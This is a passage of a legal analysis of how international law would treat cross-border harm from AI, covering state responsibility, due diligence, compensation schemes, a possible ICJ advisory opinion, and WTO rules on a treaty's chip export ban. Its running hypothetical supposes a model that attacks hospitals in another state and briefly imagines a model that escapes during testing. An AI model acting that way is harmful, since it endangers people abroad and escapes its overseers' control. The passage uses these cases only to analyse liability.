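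State responsibility is harder to establish for contractors. Article 5 covers a private body that national law empowers to exercise public authority, such as a company that runs a prison, while it is acting in that capacity. The state would therefore be responsible if a firm with legal power to refuse entry at a border used an AI system that wrongly turned refugees away. If a firm merely sold the software to the border police, the state would be responsible for the police's use of it but not for the firm's conduct.

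Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. If a ministry in State A hires hackers to attack State B with an AI agent, the attack counts as State A's own act. Cases are harder when a government supports a group without ordering the particular act. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the ICJ found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels, but it did not attribute their abuses to the United States, because that required "effective control" over the operations in which they took place. In the Tadić case (1999), the UN criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test for organised armed groups, which required only "overall control", meaning that the state helped to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military activities as well as paying for them.

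Zigane, in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, prefers the looser Tadić test where armed groups use AI, because opaque software makes it very hard to prove that a state directed a specific violation. That is a reasonable argument about what the law should be, but the ICJ rejected the test for state responsibility in 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia. The test would not help State B much either, since the Tadić tribunal designed it for groups with a military hierarchy. State A may have subsidised and licensed its AI company and bought its products, but none of that amounts to planning an attack on hospitals.

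Under Article 11, a state also becomes responsible for private conduct if it later acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own. After militants seized the United States embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to prolong it, and the ICJ held that this turned the militants into agents of the state. State A would have to do something similar, such as announcing that the blackout served its purposes and refusing to let the company end it. Expressing satisfaction at the blackout would not be enough.

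Finally, Article 16 makes a state responsible for knowingly helping another state to commit a wrongful act, provided the act would also have been wrongful if the helper had committed it. Zigane adds a condition from the ILC's commentary that the helper must intend to facilitate the wrongful act. She thinks American military aid to Israel meets all the conditions, partly because the US government had learned from UN reports of violations involving AI. Her evidence of intent is weaker, because a state can have a policy of supporting an ally's military operations without intending to facilitate the unlawful ones.

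| Route | AI run by an army | AI run by a contractor | The company in the example incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| State organ | Yes | No, unless national law makes the contractor an organ | No |
| Public authority | Not needed | Yes, while it uses a public power that the law gives it | No |
| Instructions or control | Not needed | Yes, if the government ordered or controlled the operation | No, because nobody in government ordered or controlled the attack |
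| Adoption afterwards | Not needed | Possible | Only if State A embraced the attack as its own |
| Aid to another state | Yes, if the army knowingly helps another state's unlawful attack | Yes, if the contractor acts for the state when it gives that help | Only if another state used the model for the attack and State A knowingly helped |

### If no human chose the target

The table treats an army's AI system like any other military equipment. Some lawyers doubt that this works when the system acts without anyone approving the particular strike.

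Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, reads the 2001 articles as requiring that a person acting for the state contributed to the violation through an act or a failure to act. If a soldier uses object recognition as a visual aid, the soldier's conduct is enough. An air defence system in automatic mode may leave its operator too little time to intervene, so Boutin looks instead to the people who decided to switch it on and set its limits. She takes the same approach when an operator formally approves the software's recommendations but cannot really evaluate them.

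Boutin therefore finds no gap in responsibility for present systems. She is less comfortable with a hypothetical future system that develops beyond human control, because its link to any human decision might be too weak to make the state responsible. Lawyers could then use Article 8 to treat the machine itself as acting under the state's direction, but she dislikes this solution because it implies that machines can be agents with their own legal standing.

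In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, Pacholska (2022) imagines an army base protected by an automatic weapon. Villagers carrying machetes flee towards the base at night, pursued by an armed group. In one version of the story, the weapon fires on them without anyone confirming the target. She considers the state clearly responsible, because the commander is an organ of the state and should not have deployed such a weapon.

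Pacholska worries that blaming the commander could be unfair, because a very complex weapon might pass its legal review, be used in the kind of battle its testers had planned for, and still malfunction. She suggests that the law could treat fully autonomous weapons as agents of the state and apply the rules for state organs to them, so that nobody would have to blame an officer. She relies on a 1949 opinion in which the ICJ defined an agent of the United Nations broadly, as any person through whom the organisation acts. She accepts that the judges had humans in mind and that she is proposing future law.

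Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024) rejects both approaches. It objects that Boutin makes attribution depend on causation, which the 2001 articles do not do. It objects to Pacholska's proposal because the "organs", "entities" and "groups" in the articles all consist of humans, and nothing in existing law extends those words to machines. The essay overstates Boutin's position when it says she absolves the state of responsibility for fully autonomous systems, since she offers Article 8 as a possible, if unattractive, answer.

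Verfassungsblog has the better reading of the present law. An officer's decision to deploy a weapon is the state's conduct whether or not it caused anything. But the state is responsible only if that decision also breaks a rule, and carefully deploying a well-tested weapon may not. Pacholska's proposal would matter most in that situation, because under it the machine's own conduct could be the breach. States could reach much the same result by agreeing to pay for any harm their autonomous weapons cause, though Boutin notes that this would need new rules.

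None of this helps State B in the example incident. Even Pacholska would treat a system as a state's agent only if it is a weapon the state deploys, and State A neither built nor used the model.

### The failure to prevent harm

State B can base its claim on what State A's own officials failed to do, without having to attribute the company's conduct to State A. Officials are organs of the state, so their failures are attributable to it. In the Tehran case, the ICJ held Iran responsible even for the period before it adopted the embassy seizure, when the militants were still private individuals, because Iranian authorities had done nothing to protect the embassy.

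The ICJ took the same approach to companies in its climate opinion. Some governments had argued that they were not responsible for private emissions. The Court replied that the wrongful act is the state's breach of its obligation, not the emission itself, and that a state can commit such a breach by failing to regulate private emitters with due diligence. Boutin applies this principle to AI developers, though mainly through human rights law, and rejects the excuse that technology companies operate in too many countries for any one country to regulate them.

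This is the usual route for private AI, and it makes the breach the difficult part of State B's case. State B must first show that State A owed it a relevant duty at the time, since Article 13 rules out retroactive obligations. Unless a treaty already imposes such a duty, State B must persuade a court that the no-harm rule covers AI. It must then show that State A's officials knew or should have known of the risk and did less about it than due care required. State A could not excuse itself on the ground that its own law gave them no power over the company, because under Article 3 international law determines whether conduct is wrongful, regardless of national law.

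State B must also trace the attack to the model, and most of the evidence will be in State A, including the test results, the company's records and the officials' emails. The ICJ faced a similar problem in the Corfu Channel case. It refused to reverse the burden of proof merely because Albania controlled its waters, but it let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, since Britain could not investigate there. State B could ask for the same treatment. Its argument would be good if State A refused to hand over the logs, but weaker if the logs had never existed.

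Under Article 14, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event when the event occurs. This is hard to reconcile with the climate opinion, but the disagreement no longer matters to State B once its patients have died, because the event has then occurred.

### Causation and compensation

According to the ICJ's climate opinion, a claim for reparation needs a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury. In a climate case, a claimant has to connect an event, such as a storm, to global warming, and then connect the damage to a particular state or group of states. The Court accepted that this causal link is more tenuous than in a case of local pollution, but thought it could be proved on the facts of an individual case.

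Harm from AI would often be easier to trace to its source than harm from climate change. Investigators might be able to prove that one model attacked one set of hospitals. The harder step, as in the Srebrenica case, is linking the deaths to State A's carelessness.

Two other ICJ cases are more helpful to State B. Albania had to pay Britain's full claim of about £844,000 for failing to warn of the mines, regardless of who had laid them. State A could likewise owe the whole loss, rather than a share, if its carelessness was a sufficient cause. In the other case, Uganda had occupied the Congolese district of Ituri and failed to prevent abuses there by armed groups. In 2022 the Court required Uganda to prove that particular injuries in Ituri had not resulted from its failure. Because the evidence was patchy, the Court awarded the Democratic Republic of the Congo global sums totalling $325 million,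 without calculating an exact amount for each victim.

The Court shifted the burden to Uganda because it was an occupying power, with far more authority over Ituri than a regulator has over a software company. State B might still argue that State A should bear the same burden because it ran no tests, so no one can know what they would have found. A court could extend the reasoning to AI, but State B should not assume that it would.

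If State B proves its case, it is entitled to more than compensation under the 2001 articles. State A must stop any continuing breach, which might mean ordering the company to shut the model down. It might also have to withdraw a licence, since the ICJ said in the climate opinion that ending a breach could require a government to revoke the measures that constituted it. State A may also have to guarantee that the breach won't happen again, perhaps by passing a law on testing.

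Reparation for the damage already done takes three forms:

- **Restitution** restores the earlier situation as far as possible, for example by repairing hospital networks.
- **Compensation** covers financially assessable losses that restitution leaves, including medical costs and established loss of profits.
- **Satisfaction** covers what money can't repair, through an acknowledgement or a formal apology.

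Under Article 39, State B would recover less if its own negligence contributed to the injury. For example, if its hospitals had ignored a security update for a year, State A would cite this to reduce what it owes.

### Force majeure and necessity

State A might argue that the model's behaviour was force majeure. Article 23 excuses a breach when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, makes it "materially impossible" to perform the obligation. Verfassungsblog predicts that states will make this argument by pointing to the unpredictability of AI, and that it will probably succeed as long as the state can show that it had some regulation in place.

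This seems too generous to State A. Its obligation was to take reasonable care, and the model didn't prevent officials from passing laws or ordering tests before the release. If they took enough care, State A committed no breach and doesn't need an excuse. If they didn't, the surprise can't explain their failure, because it came afterwards. The defence also fails where the state's own conduct helped create the situation or where the state accepted the risk.

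The force majeure defence is stronger when a state's own weapons cause the harm. Pacholska notes that lawyers usually treat a simple mechanical malfunction as force majeure, but not a design fault that the state should have noticed. With a machine-learning system, it may be hard to tell which of the two occurred, because nobody wrote the faulty behaviour into the design.

Necessity, under Article 25, is narrower still. The state must have had no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and it must not have seriously damaged an essential interest of the state to which it owed the duty. State A would almost certainly fail if it argued that it had to let its developer move fast or lose a race to a rival, because losing a race is not usually an imminent peril and State B's hospitals are an essential interest too. In 1997 the ICJ rejected Hungary's plea that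 ecological dangers had forced it to abandon a dam project, partly because those dangers were too uncertain and distant.

The defence of necessity could be more useful to State B. Suppose the model's attack is continuing, State A does not answer State B's calls, and State B's engineers break into the data centre's systems to stop the attack. That might violate State A's sovereignty, but State B could plead necessity without proving that State A had done anything wrong. State B might still have to pay for damage to other customers' computers, because Article 27 leaves open whether compensation is owed even if the defence succeeds.

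### Who may complain, and what they may do

As the injured state, State B can invoke State A's responsibility. If it claims for damage to its citizens or private hospitals rather than for injury to itself, Article 44 may require those citizens or hospitals to try State A's courts first, provided those courts offer an effective remedy. If the data centre was in a third country that was also careless, State B can pursue both governments, but it cannot recover more than its total loss.

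Other states can complain only if State A owed them the duty as well. Article 48 allows this if the duty protects the collective interest of a group of states they belong to, or if it is an *erga omnes* obligation. A state unharmed by the model could demand that State A end the breach and compensate State B, but it could not claim compensation for itself. The ICJ made the same distinction in its climate opinion for the *erga omnes* duty to protect the climate.

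The basic rules of humanitarian law are owed to all states, as Zigane points out, so any state could object to an army's use of AI to attack civilians. It is unclear whether a duty to prevent AI disasters is also owed to all states, which would let any state object to a regulator's carelessness. The ILC's 2026 project on *erga omnes* obligations could supply a method for deciding, but that work has only begun. The question would be simpler for parties to the example treaty. Its limits on dangerous training runs protect them collectively, so a party could complain about a breach before anyone was hurt.

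A state with a valid complaint may have no court to take it to. In that case, it may try countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that put pressure on the wrongdoer to comply. State B could, for example, stop performing a data-sharing agreement with State A. The articles require State B to first call on State A to comply and, unless the matter is urgent, to give notice and offer to negotiate. The measure must be temporary, proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. It may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights, so State B could not cut power to State A's hospitals. Trade measures raise separate problems under trade agreements.

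Countermeasures are a risky remedy for harm caused by AI because they are lawful only if State A broke the law. If a court later decided that State A had taken due care, or that the no-harm rule did not cover AI, State B would itself have broken the law by suspending the agreement.

It is even less certain how other states may respond. Zigane reads Article 54 as allowing them to act against breaches of *erga omnes* obligations, for instance by halting exports of autonomous weapons or cutting off access to digital infrastructure. But the article only preserves any right they have to take "lawful measures", and leaves open whether those include countermeasures. A state usually needs no special permission to stop selling weapons or cloud services, unless it has promised to supply them.

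### When everyone was careful

Suppose State A tested the model thoroughly and the blackout happened anyway. State A has breached no obligation, so it does not have to compensate anyone. The families could sue the company, but they would have to find a court that would hear the case and prove fault or a defect. Even then, the company might be unable to pay. This gap seems especially serious for a technology as unpredictable as AI.

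States have closed similar gaps by agreeing to pay for damage even when they are not at fault, most clearly in the 1972 space liability convention. A launching state is "absolutely liable" for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, with no upper limit. This applies even if the rocket belonged to a private company, because "launching state" includes any state from whose territory an object is launched. In 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars for the search and clean-up, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million in 1981 without admitting liability.

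The same rule for AI would make State A pay for the blackout even though its testing was excellent. State B would still have to trace the attack, but it would not need to prove what officials knew. The comparison with satellites is fairly good for a model that escapes while its developer is testing it. It is worse for a model that thousands of customers use, because a customer may have requested the action that caused the harm, and no customer requested that the satellite fall on Canada. Governments may also be reluctant to accept unlimited liability for products that private companies sell at a profit.

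The ILC took a more modest approach in its 2006 non-binding principles on allocating loss from cross-border harm, which place the primary liability on the operator of a hazardous activity, not on the state. Under the principles, the host state should make the operator liable without proof of fault, require it to carry insurance or other financial security, and ensure that more money is available if that runs out. Foreign victims should have the same access to the host state's courts as its own citizens. The principles define the operator as whoever controls the activity when the incident occurs. For AI, that could be the developer, a cloud provider or a customer. Like the ILC's articles on prevention, the principles cover only harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences.

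*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) compares several existing compensation schemes and outlines what a global system for AI might include. One is the no-fault programme that the World Health Organization and its partners set up for injuries from Covid-19 vaccines. It paid victims without a lawsuit, even in countries with weak courts. Another is the nuclear liability scheme under the Paris Convention and its supplement, which makes the reactor operator liable even without fault and requires it to have cover of at least €700 million. The state concerned adds at least €500 million of public money, and the member states together add at least €300 million.

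Tran thinks that AI will probably need a similar combination of strict liability, pooled funds and risk-sharing between states, but deliberately does not design an institution. To set up such a scheme, governments would have to define an "AI incident" and decide who pays. A small company that adapts somebody else's model could not bear as much liability as a reactor operator can, and high insurance requirements might exclude poorer countries. Public backing could leave taxpayers with the losses while companies keep the profits. It is also harder to justify for AI than for vaccines, which protect everybody. Tran also doubts that the United States and China would agree on a scheme while they compete over the technology.

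Deciding who pays is easier for frontier AI than for AI in general. The example treaty's compute threshold would already identify a small number of developers, many of them wealthy, and governments could require each to carry insurance as a condition of its licence. But the treaty has no compensation clause, so if State A complied with all five clauses and the model still disabled the hospitals, State B would have no better claim to compensation than it has now.

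## What could the International Court of Justice be asked, and what would its opinion change?

Before any disaster happens, the UN General Assembly could ask the ICJ whether the no-harm rule covers frontier AI. Neither the United States nor China could veto the request. The opinion would not be binding, but if the Court said yes, State B would no longer have to argue by analogy that the rule applies, which is the weakest part of its case. The Court could also say no, or say very little, and a badly worded question would make either outcome more likely.

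### Who can ask

Article 96 of the UN Charter lets the General Assembly and the Security Council ask the Court for an advisory opinion on "any legal question". Other UN organs and specialised agencies may ask if the Assembly has authorised them, but only about legal questions arising within the scope of their activities. The Center for Progressive Reform's *The General Assembly's Request for an Advisory Opinion from the ICJ* notes that a single government can't ask. State B would therefore have to persuade other states to support a request.

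Under Article 18 of the Charter, "important questions" need two-thirds of the states present and voting, and other questions need a simple majority. Abstentions don't count as votes. In practice, a simple majority has been enough for a request. In December 1994 the Assembly voted 78 to 43, with 38 abstentions, to ask the Court about nuclear weapons, and the Court answered even though the vote was just short of two-thirds.

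In 1993 the World Health Organization (WHO) asked the Court a similar question: whether using nuclear weapons in war would be unlawful, given the effects on health and the environment. In July 1996 the Court held, by 11 votes to 3, that it had no power to answer. The WHO is authorized to deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, but those effects are the same whether or not the use is lawful, so legality was outside its remit. The Court would probably refuse a question about catastrophic risks from AI for the same reason if it came from the UN's telecommunications agency, which runs an annual AI summit.

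The Court may decline to answer even when it has the power to do so, because under Article 65 of its Statute it "may" give an opinion but does not have to. It has said that it would need "compelling reasons" to refuse, and it has never found any. Its predecessor refused once, in 1923, when the League of Nations asked about a dispute between Finland and Soviet Russia. Russia was not a League member and had not consented.

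### The climate request

Palau began campaigning for an advisory opinion on climate change in 2011. According to IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, supporters postponed the attempt after the United States pushed back and they began to fear losing foreign aid.

The successful attempt began in 2019, when 27 law students at the University of the South Pacific wrote to the region's governments. Vanuatu took up the idea and built a coalition. Power Law Africa's *UN* (2023) puts the number of co-sponsors at 132. On 29 March 2023 the Assembly made the request by adopting resolution 77/276 by consensus.

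The timeline in the UN General Assembly's copy of the opinion shows that the Court extended the deadline for written statements twice, from 20 October 2023 to 22 March 2024, mostly because small states and regional organisations wanted more time. According to IISD's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025), governments and organisations filed 91 written statements and 62 comments, a record for advisory proceedings. In December 2024 the judges heard 96 states and 11 organisations over two weeks.

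The Court gave its opinion on 23 July 2025, almost 28 months after the request. The opinion was unanimous, although judges added 12 separate opinions. UCLouvain's *ICJ, Advisory Opinion of 23 July 2025, Obligations of States* describes it as only the Court's fifth unanimous advisory opinion.

Vanuatu then asked the Assembly to endorse the opinion. Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026) explains that governments could in principle reject the Court's reading of the law, so a vote to affirm the opinion signals that they accept it.

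On 20 May 2026 the Assembly adopted resolution 80/263, on the Court's climate change opinion, by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen voted against, according to IISD's *UN Initiates Follow-up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change*. The UN General Assembly's draft, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on the obligations of States* (2026), describes the opinion as "an authoritative contribution to the clarification of existing international law", calls on states to comply with the duties the Court identified, and asks the Secretary-General to report on ways to advance compliance.

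The debate was bad-tempered. UN Transcripts' *General Assembly* (2026) records the American delegate objecting that the text treated a non-binding opinion as "irrefutably authoritative". She also said the Court was wrong to find a duty to prevent harm to the global climate as a whole. Saudi Arabia saw no legal basis for following up a non-binding opinion. It and its allies proposed four amendments. They withdrew two, and the Assembly rejected the other two.

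Some of the 141 also had doubts. The United Kingdom had co-sponsored the original request and voted for the endorsement, but its deputy ambassador, Young, said in *The UK's explanation of vote on the UN General Assembly resolution* that it still had reservations about applying customary law to climate protection. Governments with such reservations will probably also have them about applying customary law to AI.

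### What a non-binding opinion can do

The climate opinion has so far influenced legal work more than energy policy. *What Impact for the ICJ's Ambitious Climate Case in an Era of Climate Backslide?* (Tabak, 2026) judged that concrete policy advances had been limited. *UN* (Climate Rights International, 2026) criticizes the General Assembly's follow-up for ruling out any assessment of whether states comply. But *In a general manner* (Papadaki, 2026) found that the opinion has featured in every topic on the International Law Commission's current programme, including compensation and due diligence. If the ICJ gave an opinion on AI, the Commission would probably use it in the same way.

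An ICJ advisory opinion can have more effect once other courts rely on it. In 2019 the Court advised that Britain must end its administration of the Chagos Islands, which it had separated from Mauritius before Mauritian independence. Britain replied that the opinion was not binding. In 2021, judges at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, who were hearing a boundary case between Mauritius and the Maldives, treated the opinion as having settled that the islands belonged to Mauritius. In May 2025 Britain signed a treaty recognising Mauritian sovereignty over the islands.

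State B could hope for something similar. If the ICJ had already advised that host states must take care over frontier AI, a later court would probably start from that duty and go straight to whether State A had met it.

The proceedings would be useful in themselves, because dozens of governments would have to state their legal position on AI. Most now talk about principles and voluntary commitments. Papadaki notes that the Commission has cited states' pleadings in the climate case as evidence of which general principles the community of nations recognises. Pleadings on AI could also be evidence of *opinio juris*, for or against a duty.

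### A question about AI

As of early December 2026, no UN body has asked the Court for an opinion on AI, and no government appears to have formally proposed one. TEDIC's *Artificial intelligence and human rights* describes a hearing on AI held by the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, but such a hearing is not a request to a court.

A request could follow the climate model, with one part on duties and another on consequences. For illustration:

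> Especially in light of the UN Charter, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the duty of due diligence, and every state's duty not to let others use its territory to injure other states:
>
> (a) What obligations do states have under international law to assess and reduce the risk that frontier AI models developed by companies within their jurisdiction or control will cause significant harm in other states?
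>
> (b) If such a model has caused significant harm in another state, what are the legal consequences for the state that hosts the model's developer (i) if the host state did not meet those obligations, and (ii) if it did?

The opening list is modelled on the one in the climate request, which steered the judges towards particular treaties and duties. The climate list included the Paris Agreement and the UN's framework convention on climate change, but the AI list has no AI treaty to cite.

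The word "risk" in part (a) is deliberate. If part (a) mentioned only preventing harm, the Court could repeat the Corfu Channel formula, which concerned a danger Albania already knew about, without saying whether states must take precautions against AI.

Judge Yusuf's criticism of the climate opinion explains the wording of part (b). The Assembly had asked about the consequences for states that "have caused significant harm" to the climate, especially with respect to small islands and other vulnerable countries. The Court decided to answer "in a general manner", without considering any particular state or group of states. Yusuf thought the Court had rewritten the question to avoid discussing the largest emitters. Verfassungsblog's *Looking for an African Perspective on the ICJ's Climate Advisory Opinion* (2025) summarises his view that the result was a "learned scholarly dissertation" rather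 than a practical answer.

A general answer would be even less useful for AI, because very few countries host frontier developers. State A would learn little from an opinion that said only that all states must be careful. Part (b) therefore asks specifically about host states. The judges might still generalise, as they did in 2025, and the narrower wording would lose votes because everyone would know which countries it referred to.

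Yusuf also wanted the Court to consider liability for harm from lawful acts, but the Court thought the Assembly hadn't asked about that. Part (b)(ii) would put that question to the Court, because it covers the version of the example incident in which State A tested the model properly and people died anyway. Including it is risky. The Court would quite likely answer that a careful state owes nothing unless it has agreed to pay, and companies and governments would then quote that answer for decades.

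The draft leaves out military uses of AI. A more ambitious version could include them by citing the UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain and implications for peace* (2024), which affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. But the Court would then have to consider self-defence, an issue on which it could not reach a definitive conclusion in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons.

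Papadaki defends the Court for answering in general terms, which she thinks left room for the law to develop case by case and made the opinion easier for the International Law Commission to use. But she also observes that the Court picked out five phrases in part (b) of the climate question as decisive, and that "future generations" was not among them. Drafters of a question to the Court can't assume that the judges will treat every phrase as important.

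### The warning from 1996

The Assembly asked whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was "in any circumstance permitted under international law". The Court found that such threat or use would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but said it could not "conclude definitively" whether it would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake.

The judges split seven to seven on that paragraph, and it passed only on the president's casting vote. Three of the seven who voted against it thought that using nuclear weapons was always unlawful. Another, Judge Higgins, objected that the Court should not have declined to decide. The nuclear powers had no reason to change their policies, since deterrence concerns exactly the situation the Court left open.

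The words "in any circumstance" made this outcome more likely, because the judges had to consider the hardest case. A question about whether states may train AI that nobody can control would have the same effect. A state might answer that it had to train such AI because a rival was about to build a system that could defeat it. If the Court accepted that it couldn't rule on cases where a state's survival was threatened, every government in an AI race would say that its own survival was threatened.

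A question about the standard of care avoids some of this. The Court can say that a state must assess risks and regulate its companies, and it need not decide whether any particular model is forbidden. State A could still argue that competition made caution unreasonable, but that argument would concern how much care it owed and would not claim a complete exception.

### Is it worth asking?

The Court would have less agreed science than it had on climate change, when the judges met a group of authors from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change before the hearings. But it would not need to settle how likely human extinction is. The AI companies' disclosures about hacking already provide much of the evidence needed to show a risk of serious harm abroad. Waiting for the UN's new scientific panel on AI to publish more would help establish the other risks.

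The lack of AI treaties is harder to overcome. In the climate opinion, the Court could judge a state's diligence partly by whether it complied with the climate treaties. For AI, the Court would have to describe reasonable care almost from scratch, and might say only that states must take "appropriate measures". Even so, if the Court confirmed in a single sentence that the duty to prevent risk extends beyond the environment, it would settle the point on which State B is most likely to lose.

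The Court could equally say that existing law does not extend that far. The United States and the United Kingdom would probably argue, as they have about cyberspace, that nobody has shown enough state practice and *opinio juris*. If the judges agreed, State B would be worse off than it is now, when it can at least argue the point. Supporters of a treaty might mind less, since a clear statement that existing law has a gap would be a good reason to fill it.

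The main AI states would resist. The United States told the Assembly in May 2026 that it had not supported the climate request, and it opposes global governance of AI. It can't block a vote, but Palau's experience shows that it can discourage one. It could also ignore the opinion, which would matter more for AI than it did for climate change. Every country emits greenhouse gases, so a climate opinion can do some good even if the largest emitters dismiss it. If the United States and China both dismissed an opinion on frontier AI, most of the relevant companies would be unaffected.

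Twenty-eight months is a long time in AI, but the Court can move faster. The International Court of Justice's *The General Assembly of the United Nations requests an advisory opinion from* (2024) records that on 19 December 2024 the Assembly asked about Israel's obligations towards the UN and other organisations in the occupied Palestinian territory. The Court answered ten months later. An urgent AI request would leave poorer countries less time to prepare, and they were the ones that repeatedly asked for extensions in the climate case.

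Part (a) seems worth asking once the UN panel has produced a substantial report, provided that supporters have checked that they have enough votes. Part (b)(ii) is less worth asking, and a coalition that mainly wants a compensation scheme should negotiate one instead.

### Suing State A instead

If the disaster had already happened, State B would want a judgment, because judgments bind the parties and only a judgment could order State A to pay. The Court can also order binding interim measures within weeks, which might require State A to shut the model down.

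But the Court can hear a case between states only if both have consented. States can consent by agreeing to submit a particular dispute, by joining a treaty that sends disputes to the Court, or by accepting its jurisdiction in advance through a general declaration. The United States withdrew its declaration in the 1980s, during the Nicaragua case, and China has none. The example treaty has no clause on disputes, so joining it would not help State B to sue. An *erga omnes* duty would not help either. As Papadaki notes, such a duty lets more states complain, but each of them still needs the other side's consent.

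In 2014 the Marshall Islands sued all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate disarmament, relying partly on the 1996 opinion. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance, so only those three cases went ahead. The Court dismissed them in 2016 because the Marshall Islands had not made its dispute with each country clear enough before suing. The president's casting vote decided the British case. State B should therefore send State A a formal legal complaint before filing a case.

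If State A refused to appear, State B's allies could ask the Assembly to request an opinion on the incident. State A would object that this was a way to bring the lawsuit without its consent, as Britain did over Chagos. The Court rejected that objection because the request concerned decolonisation, a long-standing concern of the Assembly, and not just a dispute between two countries. The Assembly has discussed AI for only a few years, so the objection would have a better chance if the question were about who should pay for one blackout.

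### Regional courts

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights is easier to approach, because any member of the Organization of American States can request an opinion on its own. The court's annual report, *Función Consultiva*, records that Mexico asked in 2022 about private arms companies and their effects on human rights. A question about AI companies would be fairly similar. The court would also be receptive, since it holds states responsible for serious harm abroad from activities on their territory. It claims that it can advise on the human rights duties of every member of the organisation, including the United States, which doesn't accept that those duties are binding.

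Even a non-governmental organisation can ask the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights for an advisory opinion, if the African Union recognises it. The Pan African Lawyers Union requested one on climate change in May 2025, and IGSD's *International Environmental Law and Policy 6th Ed Supplement Climate Change AOs* (2026) lists the request as still pending in August 2026. The European Court of Human Rights is much less accessible. Some national supreme courts can ask it about cases already before them, and the Committee of Ministers can also ask questions, but not about the scope of the rights the court protects.

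A regional opinion would mostly concern human rights, so it would not clarify what State A owed State B under the no-harm rule. It could still be a sensible first step. The ICJ's climate opinion cited the Inter-American Court and ITLOS several times in support of its own findings, and the ICJ could cite a favourable regional opinion on AI in the same way.

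## Could an AI treaty restrict trade with states that stay outside it?

The example treaty forbids parties to supply advanced AI chips or cloud computing to non-parties. If a non-party belongs to the World Trade Organization (WTO), as nearly every large economy does, the chip ban breaks at least one of the WTO's basic rules, so the parties need a defence. They have a decent defence on health grounds if they rewrite the ban to exempt non-parties that regulate AI well. The national security defence is narrower than some governments claim. But a party that lost its case could probably keep the ban, because the WTO has had no working appeal court since 2019.

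### Why cut non-parties off?

Suppose State A has joined the example treaty and State C has not. Developers in State A need a licence for a very large training run and must admit inspectors. If they can rent the same computing power in State C, or if State C's own companies can buy the same chips, the dangerous run still goes ahead, and State A only loses the business. The supply ban prevents this and gives State C a reason to join.

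Environmental negotiators also worry about free riders, countries that enjoy a treaty's benefits without bearing its costs. For this reason, *Non-party trade provisions in multilateral environmental agreements* urges the drafters of a plastics treaty to consider banning imports of plastic from non-parties.

The ban would also hurt people who pose no danger. A hospital in State C that wants chips to read X-rays would lose access to them. The ban would also give State C a stronger motive to build its own chip industry, which the treaty's parties could not control.

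### The ozone precedent

The closest precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), required parties to stop importing the first group of chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and to stop exporting them to non-parties in 1993. Similar bans followed for chemicals added later. The parties also agreed to list products containing the chemicals and to stop importing those products from non-parties.

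The parties to the Montreal Protocol also considered restricting trade in goods made with ozone-depleting chemicals but not containing them. Electronics were the obvious case, because manufacturers cleaned circuit boards with these chemicals. In 1993 the parties decided that such a ban was not feasible.

AI chips are more like the machinery for making ozone-destroying chemicals than like the chemicals themselves, and the Montreal Protocol's rules on machinery are much less strict. Under Article 4, parties must discourage exports of production technology to non-parties "to the fullest practicable extent" and must not offer new subsidies, credits or insurance for them, but the article does not ban the sales. The example treaty would therefore be stricter on chips, the item that matters most, than the Protocol is on the equivalent machinery.

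The Protocol also has an exception that the example treaty lacks. If a meeting of the parties finds that a non-party fully complies with the Protocol's controls and has reported its data, parties may trade with it as if it had joined.

Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that the trade measures were a large part of the reason, and writers often cite South Korea as a country that joined because of them. But nobody can cleanly separate their effect from that of the fund that paid developing countries' costs from the early 1990s, or of the substitutes that chemical companies had begun to sell. The example treaty offers no fund, and there is no substitute for a large cluster of chips. A great power could also realistically stay out of an AI treaty for decades, which never happened with the Protocol.

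No government has challenged the Protocol's trade measures at the WTO. This is only weak evidence that the measures are legal, because so few countries stayed outside the Protocol long enough to have a complaint.

### Which WTO rules would the ban break?

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) governs trade in goods. Article XI forbids members to ban or limit exports, with a few exceptions such as food shortages. Article I requires "most-favoured-nation" treatment, which means that a member that gives an advantage to trade with one country must give the same advantage to trade with every other member. This rule covers exports as well as imports. State A would sell chips to the AI treaty's other parties but not to State C, so State C would invoke both articles.

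No WTO panel, the small group of experts that hears a dispute, has ruled on export controls that a government defended as a security measure. China challenged American chip controls at the WTO in December 2022 (DS615). Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, calls the legality of those controls "a surprisingly close call", both on whether they break Articles I and XI and on whether the security exception would excuse them. Because the American controls work through licences, there is some room to argue that they are not a ban, but there is much less room to argue this for a flat prohibition like the example treaty's.

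The equal-treatment rule has lost political support. A letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2025) objects to the US government telling the WTO in December 2025 that it no longer supports most-favoured-nation treatment. But the rule still binds the United States, because a government can't release itself from a treaty rule just by announcing its opposition. State A also can't use the AI treaty to justify breaking the rule, because that treaty can't take away a non-party's WTO rights.

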